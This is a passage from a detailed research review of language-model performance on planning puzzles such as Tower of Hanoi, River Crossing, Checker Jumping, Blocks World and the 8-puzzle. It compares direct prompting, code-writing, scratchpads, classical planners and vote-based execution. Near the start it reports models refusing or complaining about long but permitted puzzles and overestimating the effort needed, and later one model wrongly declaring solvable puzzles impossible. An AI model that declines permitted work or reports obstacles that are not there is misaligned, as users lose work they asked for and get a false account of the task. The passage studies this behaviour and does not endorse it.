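| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, the two thinking models at the centre of the Apple study, had the highest refusal rates, declining nearly all of the hardest problems. The objection is therefore serious for Tower of Hanoi, but the percentages can't be applied directly to the Apple results, because the format filter there may have discarded outright refusals.

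Igbinedion and colleagues trace the behaviour partly to bad estimates. After each answer, they asked the model to estimate how many tokens the solution had needed. Models that had complained about length overestimated by about 24%, while those that had not underestimated by 19%. Among answers from the same model at the same number of disks, accuracy was 15% lower when the model complained. When a model complained and still solved the puzzle, it used 54% more tokens.

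They then trained a model on correct solutions that contained no such complaints. The complaints fell by more than half, and accuracy rose more than it did after training on all correct solutions, including those with complaints. Training on any solved Hanoi puzzles might help, but the larger gain from complaint-free solutions suggests that part of the failure was a habit that training can change.

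Still, a model that gives up on 12 disks might also have failed if it had carried on. In the three models that gave up least often, most failures were attempts that went wrong. Length also can hardly explain a failure on an 11-move River Crossing puzzle, whose solution takes a few lines to write.

### The same puzzles with newer models

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models on nine kinds of task, including all the Apple puzzles except Blocks World. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was again among them, along with newer models such as GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2. None of the models had tools, and programs checked their answers.

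Each task came in five or six levels of difficulty. In Tower of Hanoi, all six models solved the first two levels, but only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 got through the fourth. Checker Jumping was harder. Several models failed from the second level, and GPT-5 Pro got the furthest. In River Crossing, GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro stayed reliable as difficulty rose, while the other models often failed from the second level on.

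River Crossing had been the first puzzle to defeat the models in the Apple test, so this is a considerable change. The results support a later collapse in the strongest models of late 2025, but the levels do not map clearly onto N, so we can't tell exactly how many more disks or pairs these models manage. Utsho and colleagues also grade differently. They fail any answer with a formatting error, yet their checker for Checker Jumping only tests that a jump passes over an occupied square, so it would accept a red checker jumping over another red one, which the rules forbid.

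### New planning problems, old planners

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025, revised 2026) ran a much larger test, using 360 new problems they generated from eight domains of an international planning competition. The problems are harder than those in most earlier tests of language models. For example, the Blocksworld problems have up to 477 blocks, while a widely used earlier benchmark had at most five.

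Each model received the rules and the problem in PDDL, two worked examples from other domains, and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools. A standard validation program checked the plan, and a valid plan of any length counted. The researchers gave the same problems to three classical planners, with 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per problem. The best planner was Scorpion Maidu, which won one of the competition's tracks in 2023.

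| Domain (45 problems each) | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, names scrambled | Scorpion Maidu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 19 | 34 | 31 | 29 |
| Childsnack | 33 | 44 | 40 | 23 |
| Floortile | 5 | 25 | 18 | 21 |
| Miconic | 27 | 36 | 35 | 45 |
| Rovers | 9 | 16 | 15 | 31 |
| Sokoban | 10 | 15 | 14 | 22 |
| Spanner | 38 | 45 | 44 | 30 |
| Transport | 16 | 30 | 34 | 33 |
| **Total** | **157** | **245** | **231** | **234** |

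GPT-5 solved 205 of the problems, about as many as LAMA, a planner that researchers often use for comparison. This ability is recent, since OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 solved only 20 and GPT-3.5 solved none. One of GPT-5's valid plans had 1,729 steps, more than the 1,023 moves needed for ten-disk Hanoi, so a collapse after a hundred or so moves is not a fixed property of language models.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of 11 problems over Scorpion Maidu is small. Each model had one attempt per problem, and Gemini solved four more Transport problems with scrambled names than with ordinary ones, which suggests how much the scores can vary by chance. The planners also have different strengths, and using the best of the three for each domain would solve 253 problems.

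For the scrambled version, Corrêa and colleagues replaced every meaningful name with a random string, so names like "drive" no longer hinted at what an action did. This doesn't affect a classical planner, but the number of problems solved fell from 157 to 93 for DeepSeek-R1 and from 205 to 152 for GPT-5. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer, though it wrote much longer chains of thought and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens.

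Recalling familiar puzzles could still have helped Gemini. It often recognized four domains, including Sokoban, from their structure alone, but it never recognized Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner. Its net loss was seven problems across the four domains it recognized and also seven across the four it didn't, so recognition cannot account for most of its success.

Gemini trails badly in some domains. In Rovers, where a team of planetary vehicles must collect samples and send back data, Gemini solved 16 problems, while LAMA solved 34. In Sokoban, Gemini solved 15 and Scorpion Maidu solved 22. In Miconic, where a lift takes passengers to their floors, Gemini missed nine problems, while all three planners solved every one.

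The planners also need far less computing power. They run on one processor core and usually finish within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of GPU memory. Corrêa and colleagues put the difference in energy and time at several orders of magnitude, which would be reason enough to choose the planners for most practical planning.

### Planning or execution

A model that gives a correct list of moves can solve that puzzle alone, whether by working it out or by recalling a method. If the list is wrong, the model may not have known what to do on that attempt, or it may have known and lost track of a disk on move 40. An interpreter would probably help more in the second case, because it can carry out a known method without slips but doesn't supply one.

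Shojaee and colleagues tried to separate finding a method from carrying it out by adding the recursive Hanoi algorithm to the prompt. They expected the models to do better, because finding a method should take much more work than following one. The models' accuracy still collapsed at about the same number of disks. Critics answered that the models had probably learned such a well-known algorithm in training, in which case the prompt added nothing new. That would explain the result, but it would also mean that the models knew the method and still could not carry it out.

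The later version of the paper adds the same test on Checker Jumping, which is less familiar and needs fewer moves. Again the models did no better when given the algorithm. But this algorithm is a backtracking search, which tries each checker in turn, continues if the move is legal, and backs up from dead ends, so the models still had to find the right moves. With four checkers of each colour, the board has up to 630 arrangements, and the models could have had to work through many of them without running code. The direct method, which moves the colours in a fixed order, would have given them all 24 moves. The experiment therefore doesn't show that models fail when they only have to execute a known solution.

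*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) gives much better evidence of a problem with execution, at least for models that spend little effort on reasoning. It put the optimal strategy for each puzzle in the prompt and asked for every move together with the resulting position, to distinguish badly chosen moves from badly updated boards. The models included o4-mini and GPT-5.2, both at low reasoning effort. Even when given the strategy, the models became unreliable over long solutions, and they generally did worse when they wrote everything in one answer than when a fresh call handled each move.

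Both causes appear in the planning domains. A valid plan in Miconic is easy to find, because the lift can carry the passengers one at a time. Gemini's failures there probably come from having to keep track of hundreds of passengers over a very long plan. In Sokoban, the search itself is hard. Classical planners don't make tracking errors, but they also leave more than half the problems unsolved, so handing the search to a program would not make it easy.

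River Crossing with three pairs needs only a short search and a short list of moves, so it fits neither description well. In the two-pair chain of thought, Claude 3.7 Sonnet misapplied the safety rule while checking its own moves, accepting unsafe moves and rejecting safe ones. A program would apply the rule the same way every time, but the model would have to code the rule correctly.

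## The direct comparison of program-writing, scratchpads and plain prompting

Lawsen supported the critics' reply with a very small experiment. Lawsen used one prompt to ask Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 for a function in Lua, a scripting language, that prints the solution to Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. Lawsen reports "very high accuracy" but doesn't state how many times each model tried or how often it succeeded, and concedes in a footnote that the budget didn't allow enough trials for a strong statistical result.

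Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the most useful of the four models, because in the Apple test it failed to write out the moves for puzzles with far fewer than 15 disks. It can therefore write a program that solves the 15-disk puzzle even though it cannot list the moves itself. Lawsen takes this as a sign that the reasoning is intact, and Pushkin and Abbé cite the result to support the similar view that models can plan a solution they cannot carry out. But the recursive Hanoi function is a standard programming exercise that a model may remember, and the same function works for any number of disks. A better test would use puzzles whose programs are less familiar.

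### Four methods on four puzzles

Song and colleagues ran that broader test in July 2025. They used all four Apple puzzles and their prompts with two pairs of models: DeepSeek-V3 and its thinking counterpart DeepSeek-R1, and Alibaba's Qwen 3 with thinking off and on. Each model tried each puzzle at six sizes, from N = 3 to N = 13, five times with each of four methods. A valid list of moves of any length counted.

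For program-of-thought, Song and colleagues prompted for Python code without requesting reasoning first. They thought this was enough because the puzzles are fairly simple to program. The scratchpad allowed at most five calls, and the scratchpad and think-and-execute prompts each contained three worked examples.

Each cell below lists the number of successes out of five at N = 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 and 13, in that order. "All 5" means five successes at every size.

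| Puzzle and method | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanoi, direct | 5, 3, 4, 0, 0, 0 | 5, 5, 5, 0, 0, 0 | 5, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 5, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Hanoi, think-and-execute | 5, 5, 5, 0, 0, 0 | 5, 4, 3, 0, 0, 0 | 5, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 5, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Hanoi, scratchpad | 5, 5, 2, 0, 0, 0 | 5, 5, 3, 0, 0, 0 | 5, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 5, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Hanoi, program | All 5 | All 5 | All 5 | All 5 |
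| Blocks World, direct | 4, 3, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 5, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 5, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 5, 3, 2, 0, 0, 0 |
| Blocks World, think-and-execute | 5, 5, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 5, 4, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 5, 4, 2, 0, 0, 0 | 5, 3, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Blocks World, scratchpad | 5, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 5, 5, 3, 4, 4, 0 | 5, 4, 5, 0, 0, 0 | 5, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Blocks World, program | All 1 | All 5 | All 2 | All 5 |
| River Crossing, direct | All 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | All 0 | All 0 |
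| River Crossing, think-and-execute | All 0 | All 0 | All 0 | All 0 |
| River Crossing, scratchpad | All 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | All 0 | All 0 |
| River Crossing, program | All 0 | All 4 | All 0 | All 0 |
| Checker Jumping, every method | All 0 | All 0 | All 0 | All 0 |

Five runs per cell are very few. If a model succeeds with probability *p*, it gets five out of five with probability $p^5$. The lowest *p* in the usual 95% interval is the one that makes this 2.5%:

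$$p = 0.025^{1/5} \approx 0.48.$$

A score of five out of five is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 48% to 100%, four out of five with 28% to 99%, and zero out of five with 0% to 52%. A gap of one or two successes between two cells is therefore very weak evidence of a real difference.

The Hanoi result is still beyond doubt. All four models solved every size every time by writing a program, and none solved nine disks by any other method. Output limits explain only some of the zero scores without a program. At ten tokens a move, DeepSeek-V3's limit of 8,000 tokens has room for the nine-disk solution but not the 11-disk one. The other three models have limits of 32,000 or 64,000 tokens, enough for 11 disks but not 13. The limits therefore don't explain why all four models failed at nine disks.

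Blocks World is a more interesting success because thirteen blocks on three positions have about 650 billion arrangements, far too many for a simple breadth-first search in Python. If the grading is right, the two thinking models must have written programs that build the stacks by some rule or steer the search towards the goal.

The non-thinking models did worse on small Blocks World puzzles when they wrote programs. With three blocks, DeepSeek-V3 fell from four successes to one and Qwen 3 from five to two. Their combined score fell from nine out of ten to three out of ten, a drop that chance would rarely produce. A three-block puzzle takes only a few moves, and writing them down is easier than writing a planner. For these two models, writing a program helped only when the puzzle was too big to solve directly, and even then it seldom worked.

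The size of the gain on Blocks World is less certain than it looks in the table, because a weaker baseline makes any tool look better. With direct prompting, DeepSeek-R1 solved none of Song and colleagues' 20 puzzles with seven to 13 blocks, whereas Shojaee and colleagues put its collapse at 30 blocks. One possible reason for the difference is that Shojaee and colleagues discarded badly formatted answers. They also ran the model on their own servers, while Song and colleagues used DeepSeek's commercial service.

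### One program for every size

All 16 program-of-thought results stay the same from N = 3 to N = 13. That is unremarkable for scores of zero or five out of five, but three scores lie in between: DeepSeek-R1's four on River Crossing, and DeepSeek-V3's one and Qwen 3's two on Blocks World. If each model had written a new program for each run at each size, with these success rates, the chance that all three scores would stay constant over six sizes would be less than one in ten million.

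The likely explanation is that each model wrote five programs per puzzle and Song and colleagues ran each one at all six sizes. That is a sensible way to test a program, but it means DeepSeek-R1's 30 successes on Blocks World would come from only five programs. Three of Qwen 3's five programs would have been bad, failing on three blocks as well as on 13.

It also means that the data show no sign of a search limit. A program that searches too slowly should solve the small puzzles and run out of time on the large ones, but every program in the table seems either to work at all sizes or to fail at all of them. Three blocks have only 60 arrangements, and River Crossing with three pairs has only 44 legal positions, so the failures at those sizes must come from mistakes in the code, in the rules it encodes or in the format of its output.

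### Impossible scores on River Crossing

Some of the River Crossing scores cannot be right. Song and colleagues state that they kept the Apple study's boat sizes, so the larger puzzles have a three-person boat, which is too small for six or more pairs. Yet they report four successes out of five for DeepSeek-R1 at each of seven, nine, 11 and 13 pairs, none of which can be valid under the stated rules.

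Perhaps the programs or the grader used a larger boat than the paper states, or the grader didn't check the number of passengers. Or it might have accepted "no solution" as a correct answer. That would make the scores reasonable, but Song and colleagues present them as solved puzzles. The eight successes at three and five pairs are possible, although the same grader scored them.

Khan and colleagues provide some independent support for the results on small puzzles. They gave two OpenAI models, the non-thinking GPT-4o and the thinking o4-mini, a Python tool and asked them to solve river-crossing puzzles with two to five pairs. Both models succeeded, usually with a correct breadth-first search. Without the tool, o4-mini failed on five pairs and sometimes declared solvable puzzles "logically impossible". The three-pair puzzle was easier than Apple's because the boat held three people instead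 of two.

With 20 pairs and a four-person boat, GPT-4o failed and o4-mini succeeded. GPT-4o rejected an exhaustive search as too slow, which is true if the program tracks every person by name but not if it treats the pairs as interchangeable. GPT-4o then made up a plausible crossing pattern, used Python to write out the moves, and gave an invalid answer. o4-mini also began with a bad method, but it simulated the crossing, found that the method failed, and switched to moving people in pairs, which worked. Khan and colleagues interpret this as a difference between merely using a tool and reflecting on one's own strategy. They give no trial counts, so these two transcripts can't support a general ranking of the models.

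Lack of feedback may be one reason DeepSeek-V3, Qwen 3 and Qwen 3 Thinking produced no working River Crossing programs in the larger comparison, even for three pairs. They had only one attempt at each program, whereas the models that Khan and colleagues tested could run code and see the result before answering. But the two studies tested different models, so comparing their results doesn't show how much the feedback helped.

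### What the scratchpad and think-and-execute added

The scratchpad was meant to overcome limited output, but on Tower of Hanoi no model solved a larger puzzle with it than without it. DeepSeek-R1's five calls gave it room for 320,000 tokens, enough to list every move for 13 disks, but it still solved nothing beyond seven. At seven disks, its score fell from five to three with the scratchpad, and DeepSeek-V3's fell from four to two. Both drops could be due to chance.

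Results on Blocks World were mixed. DeepSeek-R1 went from no successes at seven, nine and 11 blocks to three, four and four, but had none at 13. Qwen 3 went from zero to four at five blocks and from zero to five at seven. But Qwen 3 Thinking did worse, falling from three to one at five blocks and from two to zero at seven, and DeepSeek-V3 fell from three to one at five. Song and colleagues describe a jump from 0–20% to 60–100% between three and 11 blocks. That fits DeepSeek-R1 from seven to 11 blocks, but it leaves out the models that got worse. At three blocks, direct prompting already worked at least four times in five.

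More room for output can't explain the gains. A solution to Blocks World with 13 blocks takes only about 25 moves, or some 250 tokens, though Song and colleagues cite it as a puzzle that needs extremely long answers. The worked examples in the scratchpad prompt are a more plausible cause, since the plain prompt had only the single small example from the Apple study. Recording the blocks' positions and restarting from that record may also have helped. The experiment changed all of these at once, so their effects can't be separated.

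The models' use of the scratchpad also had little to do with running out of space. On Checker Jumping and River Crossing, the two DeepSeek models tended to use all five calls, whereas the Qwen models used two at most. An 11-move crossing fits easily into one answer, so the DeepSeek models were presumably using the extra calls for an unsuccessful search. Thinking and non-thinking versions of the same model used about the same number of calls.

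Think-and-execute helped little. Song and colleagues single out DeepSeek-R1 on Blocks World as its only notable success. The model had two, two, one and one successes at the four sizes from seven to 13 blocks, while direct prompting had none. They overlook Qwen 3, which went from zero successes to four at five blocks. On Tower of Hanoi, where the model still has to trace every move itself, no model solved a puzzle with more than seven disks.

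The paper's token counts cover only Qwen 3 Thinking. They show that the multi-step methods don't necessarily use more tokens than direct prompting, and that the savings are clearest on Checker Jumping and Blocks World. Both the chain of thought and the answer got shorter. Song and colleagues suggest that tools may have guided the model towards better lines of reasoning, but the scores give little support to that idea. Every run on Checker Jumping failed, so using fewer tokens brought no gain in accuracy. On Blocks World, Qwen 3 Thinking solved ten of 30 puzzles by direct prompting, nine with think-and-execute and six with the scratchpad. The model may instead have used fewer tokens because it gave up sooner.

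### Whether thinking models gain more from tools

The paper's table gives 144 comparisons between a thinking model and its non-reasoning counterpart, across three tool methods, four puzzles at six sizes each, and two pairs of models. The thinking model is ahead in 30, behind in seven and tied in 107. These results don't support the paper's main claim that, with tools, thinking models "consistently outperform their non-reasoning counterparts across all levels of task complexity".

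Most of the ties are uninformative because both models scored zero or both scored five. On Tower of Hanoi with a program, all four models had perfect scores, so thinking cannot have added anything. Of the thinking models' 30 wins, 18 come from three program-of-thought comparisons, each repeated at six sizes: DeepSeek-R1 over DeepSeek-V3 on River Crossing and on Blocks World, and Qwen 3 Thinking over Qwen 3 on Blocks World. Their clearest defeat is on Blocks World with the scratchpad, where Qwen 3 solved all five seven-block puzzles and Qwen 3 Thinking solved none.

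The results still support a narrower claim, that thinking helps models write working programs for Blocks World. The thinking models wrote ten working programs out of ten, and the non-thinking models three out of ten. If thinking made no difference, a gap this large would turn up about once in 300 experiments. Each pair of models on its own is much weaker evidence. For example, Qwen 3 wrote two working programs out of five without thinking and five out of five with it, which could easily be luck.

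The prompt may have widened the gap between thinking and non-thinking models. It asked for code without any reasoning first, but a thinking model reasons anyway, while a non-thinking model had to start writing the program at once. So the result may show that it helps to work out a method before writing a planner, and a non-thinking model might do much better if prompted to do so. Song and colleagues did not test this.

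Even so, the Blocks World result goes against one argument that Shojaee and colleagues made for excluding tools. They asked how a model that can't reliably carry out sequential steps could be expected to write complex code. DeepSeek-R1 solved all 20 puzzles with seven or more blocks by writing programs, but none when it worked out the moves itself. A model can evidently be much better at describing a long procedure correctly than at carrying it out.

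### Why Checker Jumping scored zero

Checker Jumping is the one puzzle that no model solved by any method. Song and colleagues conclude that some hard reasoning tasks remain out of reach even with tools. For the models that wrote programs, this puts the difficulty in the wrong place. With three checkers of each colour, the board has at most 140 arrangements, and a computer can search them all in a fraction of a second. This is a complete program for the job:

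```python
from collections import deque

def solve(n):
    start = "R" * n + "_" + "B" * n
    goal = "B" * n + "_" + "R" * n
    queue, seen = deque([(start, [])]), {start}
    while queue:
        board, moves = queue.popleft()
        if board == goal:
            return moves
        gap = board.index("_")
        for src in (gap - 2, gap - 1, gap + 1, gap + 2):
            if not 0 <= src < len(board):
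                continue
            piece = board[src]
            if piece != ("R" if src < gap else "B"):
                continue    # red moves right, blue moves left
            if abs(src - gap) == 2 and board[(src + gap) // 2] == piece:
                continue    # no jumping over one's own colour
            cells = list(board)
            cells[src], cells[gap] = "_", piece
            new = "".join(cells)
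            if new not in seen:
                seen.add(new)
                queue.append((new, moves + [[piece, src, gap]]))

print(solve(3))
```

A breadth-first search can solve Checker Jumping at N = 3 and print the 15 moves in the format specified in the Apple prompt. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) also used an optimised breadth-first search to generate Checker Jumping solutions as data. A failure at N = 3 therefore can't be caused by a limit of search. Either the models wrote incorrect programs, or correct programs produced output that the grader didn't accept.

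Song and colleagues do not discuss why the programs failed, but given the puzzle's rules, some mistakes are more likely causes than others. For example, a breadth-first search would still find a valid solution if the program omitted the rule against moving checkers backwards. A backward jump undoes a pass that a later jump must repeat, and a backward slide loses distance that another move must regain, so no shortest solution contains either. The same omission could make a depth-first search fail, because the first solution it finds might move checkers back and forth on the way to the goal. The grader would reject that solution at the first backward move.

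A model might also have tried to avoid searching by using the fixed order of colours, but a program that gets this order slightly wrong soon reaches a dead end. Pushkin and Abbé give a less error-prone rule in their prompts, which list three patterns around the empty square that make a position unsolvable. Any legal move that avoids these patterns is safe. One is an empty square with two red checkers immediately to its right that have not yet reached their final places. No blue checker can jump over both, and the reds can't move back to make room. A program that tests each move for these patterns solves the puzzle at any size without searching.

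Unfamiliarity is part of the usual explanation, and Shojaee and colleagues accept that tools become valuable when no ready-made program exists. But a search program for Checker Jumping is no harder to write than one for River Crossing, which needs a more awkward safety rule. If DeepSeek-R1 really wrote four working programs out of five for River Crossing, it is odd that it wrote no working ones for Checker Jumping.

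The grader may therefore also be at fault. It passed River Crossing solutions that cannot exist, and it may also have rejected valid Checker Jumping solutions. All 480 nominal runs on Checker Jumping scored zero, including direct prompting of DeepSeek-R1 at N = 3, one size below the point where the Apple team saw that model collapse. A mismatch in how the grader reads the moves would produce this result.

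If the grader was sound and each model wrote five programs, the result is zero out of 20, which puts the average success rate below about 17%. That would mean these four models, in mid-2025, were weak at writing programs when they were not prompted to reason and could not see their code run.

Later studies of Checker Jumping do not settle the matter. Utsho and colleagues graded lists of moves, and Pushkin and Abbé deliberately barred outside tools. No later published test appears to have asked a model to write a program for the puzzle. Such a test would need only the programs, a run at N = 3, and the first move that the grader rejects.

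## Experiments with outside memory but no outside program

A program that solves these puzzles both keeps track of the position and chooses the moves. If models fail only because they lose track of the position, they should succeed when it is stored reliably, even if they still choose every move. Song and colleagues' scratchpad, which did not improve results on Tower of Hanoi, was a weak test of this idea because the model wrote the notes itself and nothing checked them. Other experiments store the position more reliably, or split the puzzle into calls so small that the model has almost nothing to remember.

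### Tower of Hanoi in short stretches

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for a fixed number of moves at a time. Each new prompt started from the position the previous answer had reached. They ran ten trials at each size from three to ten disks and reused Apple's prompts with minor changes, so the model had to find the method itself. Every answer was short, so neither the output limit nor a reluctance to write out long lists should have mattered much.

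Gemini did reasonably well up to seven disks and collapsed at eight, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Working in short stretches therefore doesn't prevent the collapse. It might delay it, but Dellibarda Varela and colleagues don't report how Gemini does on this puzzle when it gives the whole solution in a single answer. They instead compare it with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, using success rates they estimated from Apple's graphs.

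In a second version, two copies of the model took turns, each continuing from the other's latest moves. The results were worse, with failures starting at four disks. In most trials the copies made no illegal moves but went back and forth between the same positions without reaching the goal.

One likely reason is that a stored position doesn't include the plan. In the three-disk puzzle, after three moves, disk 3 is alone on the first peg and disks 1 and 2 are on the middle one. The legal moves are disk 3 to the empty peg and disk 1 to either of the other pegs. A model writing the whole list of moves can continue its pattern, but a fresh call has to work out that the small disks have just cleared the way for disk 3. It can always do this from the position alone, by finding where the largest disk must go, then where the next largest must wait, and so on down, but each added disk requires more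 reasoning.

Su and colleagues' move-by-move interface removes any doubt about the position. Their prompt included a worked three-disk solution but no general method. They found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.1 got stuck in loops and collapsed at fewer disks with the interface than when they wrote the whole solution in one answer. At eight disks, when a model returned to an earlier position, it repeated an earlier continuation about 40% of the time, although it could see its full history of moves.

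They ran each puzzle size only once, so the exact extent of the collapse is uncertain. The single runs also weaken their claim that the models follow rigid habits. As the number of disks grew, the models' choices moved further from both a perfect player's and a random player's. But if a player visits a position only once, the record holds one choice, so even a random player seems to always make that choice.

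The full history may also have hurt performance. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* gave models the plan and the knowledge they needed for a long task, and found that their accuracy per step still fell as the task went on. Long context caused only part of this decline. Models also made more mistakes when the context contained their own earlier errors, and larger models were no less prone to this.

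### The 8-puzzle with a list of legal moves

*On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (Schepanowski and Ling, 2025) gave models much less history. It used the 8-puzzle, a 3 × 3 sliding-tile puzzle that never needs more than 31 moves. GPT-5-Thinking, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the small Llama 3.1 8B each tried the same 50 random puzzles without tools.

When the models had to write the whole solution in one answer, GPT-5-Thinking had the best result, solving 30% of the puzzles. Its prompt worked through three examples of a simple search that always looked for moves that brought tiles closer to their places. With only the rules, it solved about 8%. GPT-5-mini and Gemini did worse with the examples than without them.

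After each failure, the researchers put the model back at the last valid position and allowed up to three more attempts. Gemini solved one of 50 puzzles with the plain prompt and nine with these restarts, which gave it no feedback on its mistakes. So saving the position can help, although some of the gain must come from the extra attempts. GPT-5-Thinking solved 68% of the puzzles when the researchers also told it what had gone wrong and how many moves the shortest solution took. Its successful runs averaged 49 moves, where 21 would have been enough, and took 24 minutes each.

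In the last experiment, software kept the board and listed every legal move. The model received the board, the list and its own previous move, and returned one move per call, up to 50 in all. A run ended if the board returned to an earlier position. No model solved a single puzzle. GPT-5-Thinking looped in every run, Gemini in 92% and Llama in 86%. GPT-5-mini usually kept moving until it reached the limit. It averaged 47 moves per run, which brought the tiles a combined total of only about six squares closer to their places.

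Schepanowski and Ling conclude that the models plan badly even when they don't have to track the board. That conclusion is too simple for GPT-5-Thinking, which had solved 15 of these puzzles outright. A model can find a good route in one call and return its first move, but the route isn't passed to the next call. If the model then finds a different route, the first move of the new route may undo the move it just made.

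The models had enough information to avoid the shortest loops, because the prompt showed the previous move. Any loop shorter than 12 moves must include a move that undoes the one before it. In the 12-move loop, the gap circles a two-by-two block three times. Longer loops are harder to blame on the models, since they had no record of earlier boards, although Su and colleagues' models also looped when they had that record.

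### Long crossings without any memory

Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better on River Crossing, although it had no outside memory there. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable cases, ten times each, with boats for two to four people and two to 100 pairs. With a four-person boat, the model reliably solved the puzzle even for 100 pairs, which takes 197 crossings. Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, where it collapsed, takes 255 moves, so length alone can't explain the difference. The River Crossing solution repeats one short pattern, two pairs over and one pair back, so the model never has to keep track of its place in a larger plan.

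The hardest cases were four and five pairs with a three-person boat. A search program would solve either instantly, but the solutions have no simple repeating pattern, and few of the possible crossings lead toward one.

The study overstates the role of Apple's unsolvable cases in the poor River Crossing results, since most of Apple's models had already failed at three pairs. Gemini had little trouble with the two-person boat used for three pairs and may simply have been better at the puzzle. The study also suggests that the puzzle with a three-person boat becomes easier again beyond five pairs because more solutions exist, but there are no solutions under the study's own solvability rule.

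### A million moves by voting

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MAKER that solved Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks without letting the model write a program. For each of the 1,048,575 moves, MAKER makes a separate call to GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that does not think at length.

Each call gave the model the current position, the previous move and the standard method, which alternates between moving disk 1 clockwise and making the only legal move that doesn't involve disk 1. Clockwise is the right direction for an even number of disks. The model returned the next move and the new position, which the software passed to the next call.

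For each move, the software sent the same prompt several times and counted identical answers. It accepted the first answer to get three votes more than any other. Three matching answers in a row settled the move at once, while one wrong vote among them meant that the right answer had to reach four. Suppose each call is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong calls agree on the same mistake, which is the worst case. With a required lead of *k* votes, the right answer wins with probability

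$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

Raising this to the power of 1,048,575 gives the chance of a perfect solution. For a 95% chance, the formula allows these error rates per call:

| Required lead | Highest error rate per call |
|---|---|
| 1 vote (no real voting) | 1 in 20 million |
| 2 votes | 1 in 4,500 |
| 3 votes | 1 in 270 |
| 8 votes | 1 in 9 |

GPT-4.1-mini made about one mistake in 1,000 short answers, so a lead of three votes was enough. At that error rate, requiring one more vote keeps the system reliable for about a thousand times as many moves, or ten more disks. The number of calls still doubles with every disk. Solving twenty disks took more than three million calls, and a short recursive function can print the same list of moves.

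Voting works only if each call covers very few moves. If the model made one error per 1,000 moves and each answer had to contain 5,000 moves, fewer than one answer in 100 would be right. The wrong answers would nearly all differ, so the system would need a large number of answers before any two matched.

Voting also requires the errors to be independent. Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 random steps and found none that it got wrong both times. In the full run, however, move 10,241 needed 18 votes. In many of the wrong answers, the model mistook disk 14, which was at the bottom of its peg, for the top disk. To reduce such repeated errors, the software discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Answers beyond about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time. In one of these long answers, the model treated disk 2 as movable although disk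 1 was on top of it, identified three different moves as the only legal one, and kept contradicting itself until it ran out of tokens.

MAKER does use a program to run the loop, count the votes and reject any position in which a disk is missing or appears twice, but the program does not solve the puzzle. The researchers had also divided the task into steps beforehand. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this and distinguish *execution*, which they tested, from *insight*, the discovery of a plan. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), the company's summary of the work, likewise describes MAKER as carrying out a known plan and presents planning as the next step.

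### The method and the memory together

The Hanoi experiments fall into a pattern when sorted by what the researchers supplied:

| | Model writes the whole list | Position passes from call to call |
|---|---|---|
| **No method in the prompt** | Most models collapse at seven to nine disks | Collapse at eight disks or fewer |
| **Method in the prompt** | Collapse at about the same size | 20 disks solved, with voting |

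Neither the method nor the memory helped much by itself. The bottom left result comes from Shojaee and colleagues, who added the recursive algorithm to the prompt. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) gives another reason to think that models given the method mainly make slips. It gave models an explicit rule for the ten-disk puzzle and asked for the first moves of the solution, with the disks' labels shuffled so that the models could not recite a memorized one. Accuracy fell with the number of moves in the way expected if small random errors accumulate.

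MAKER adds voting as well as memory, but voting can't explain the whole difference. At one mistake per 1,000 moves, separate calls with a method but no voting should get all 1,023 moves of the ten-disk puzzle right in about 36% of attempts. The other set-ups collapsed with fewer disks.

This comparison involves different models and prompts, and nobody has run MAKER on Tower of Hanoi with the method removed. It might not fail completely, because Meyerson and colleagues chose the method that language models most often suggest on their own, so the models can probably produce it without being given it. A written method may matter because it makes every call follow the same plan. Without it, a million calls could each use a sensible approach and still undo one another's work, as seems to have happened in the 8-puzzle.

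In a smaller experiment by Meyerson and colleagues, the model does some of the planning. GPT-4.1-mini repeatedly split a multiplication into two simpler problems and proposed a way to combine their results, and other calls voted on the proposed splits and solutions. With enough votes, the system solved every five-digit multiplication in the test and about 95% of the six-digit ones. This is a real step towards finding the method, but school textbooks already explain how to break up a multiplication. Puzzles like the 8-puzzle are a harder test because the right next move depends on a search.

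### Where voting fails

Even with the method in the prompt, voting fails if the model keeps making the same mistake. Suppose a model gets a certain move right 40% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 60%. By the formula above, requiring a lead of three votes lowers its chance of success to 23%, and a lead of ten lowers it to under 2%.

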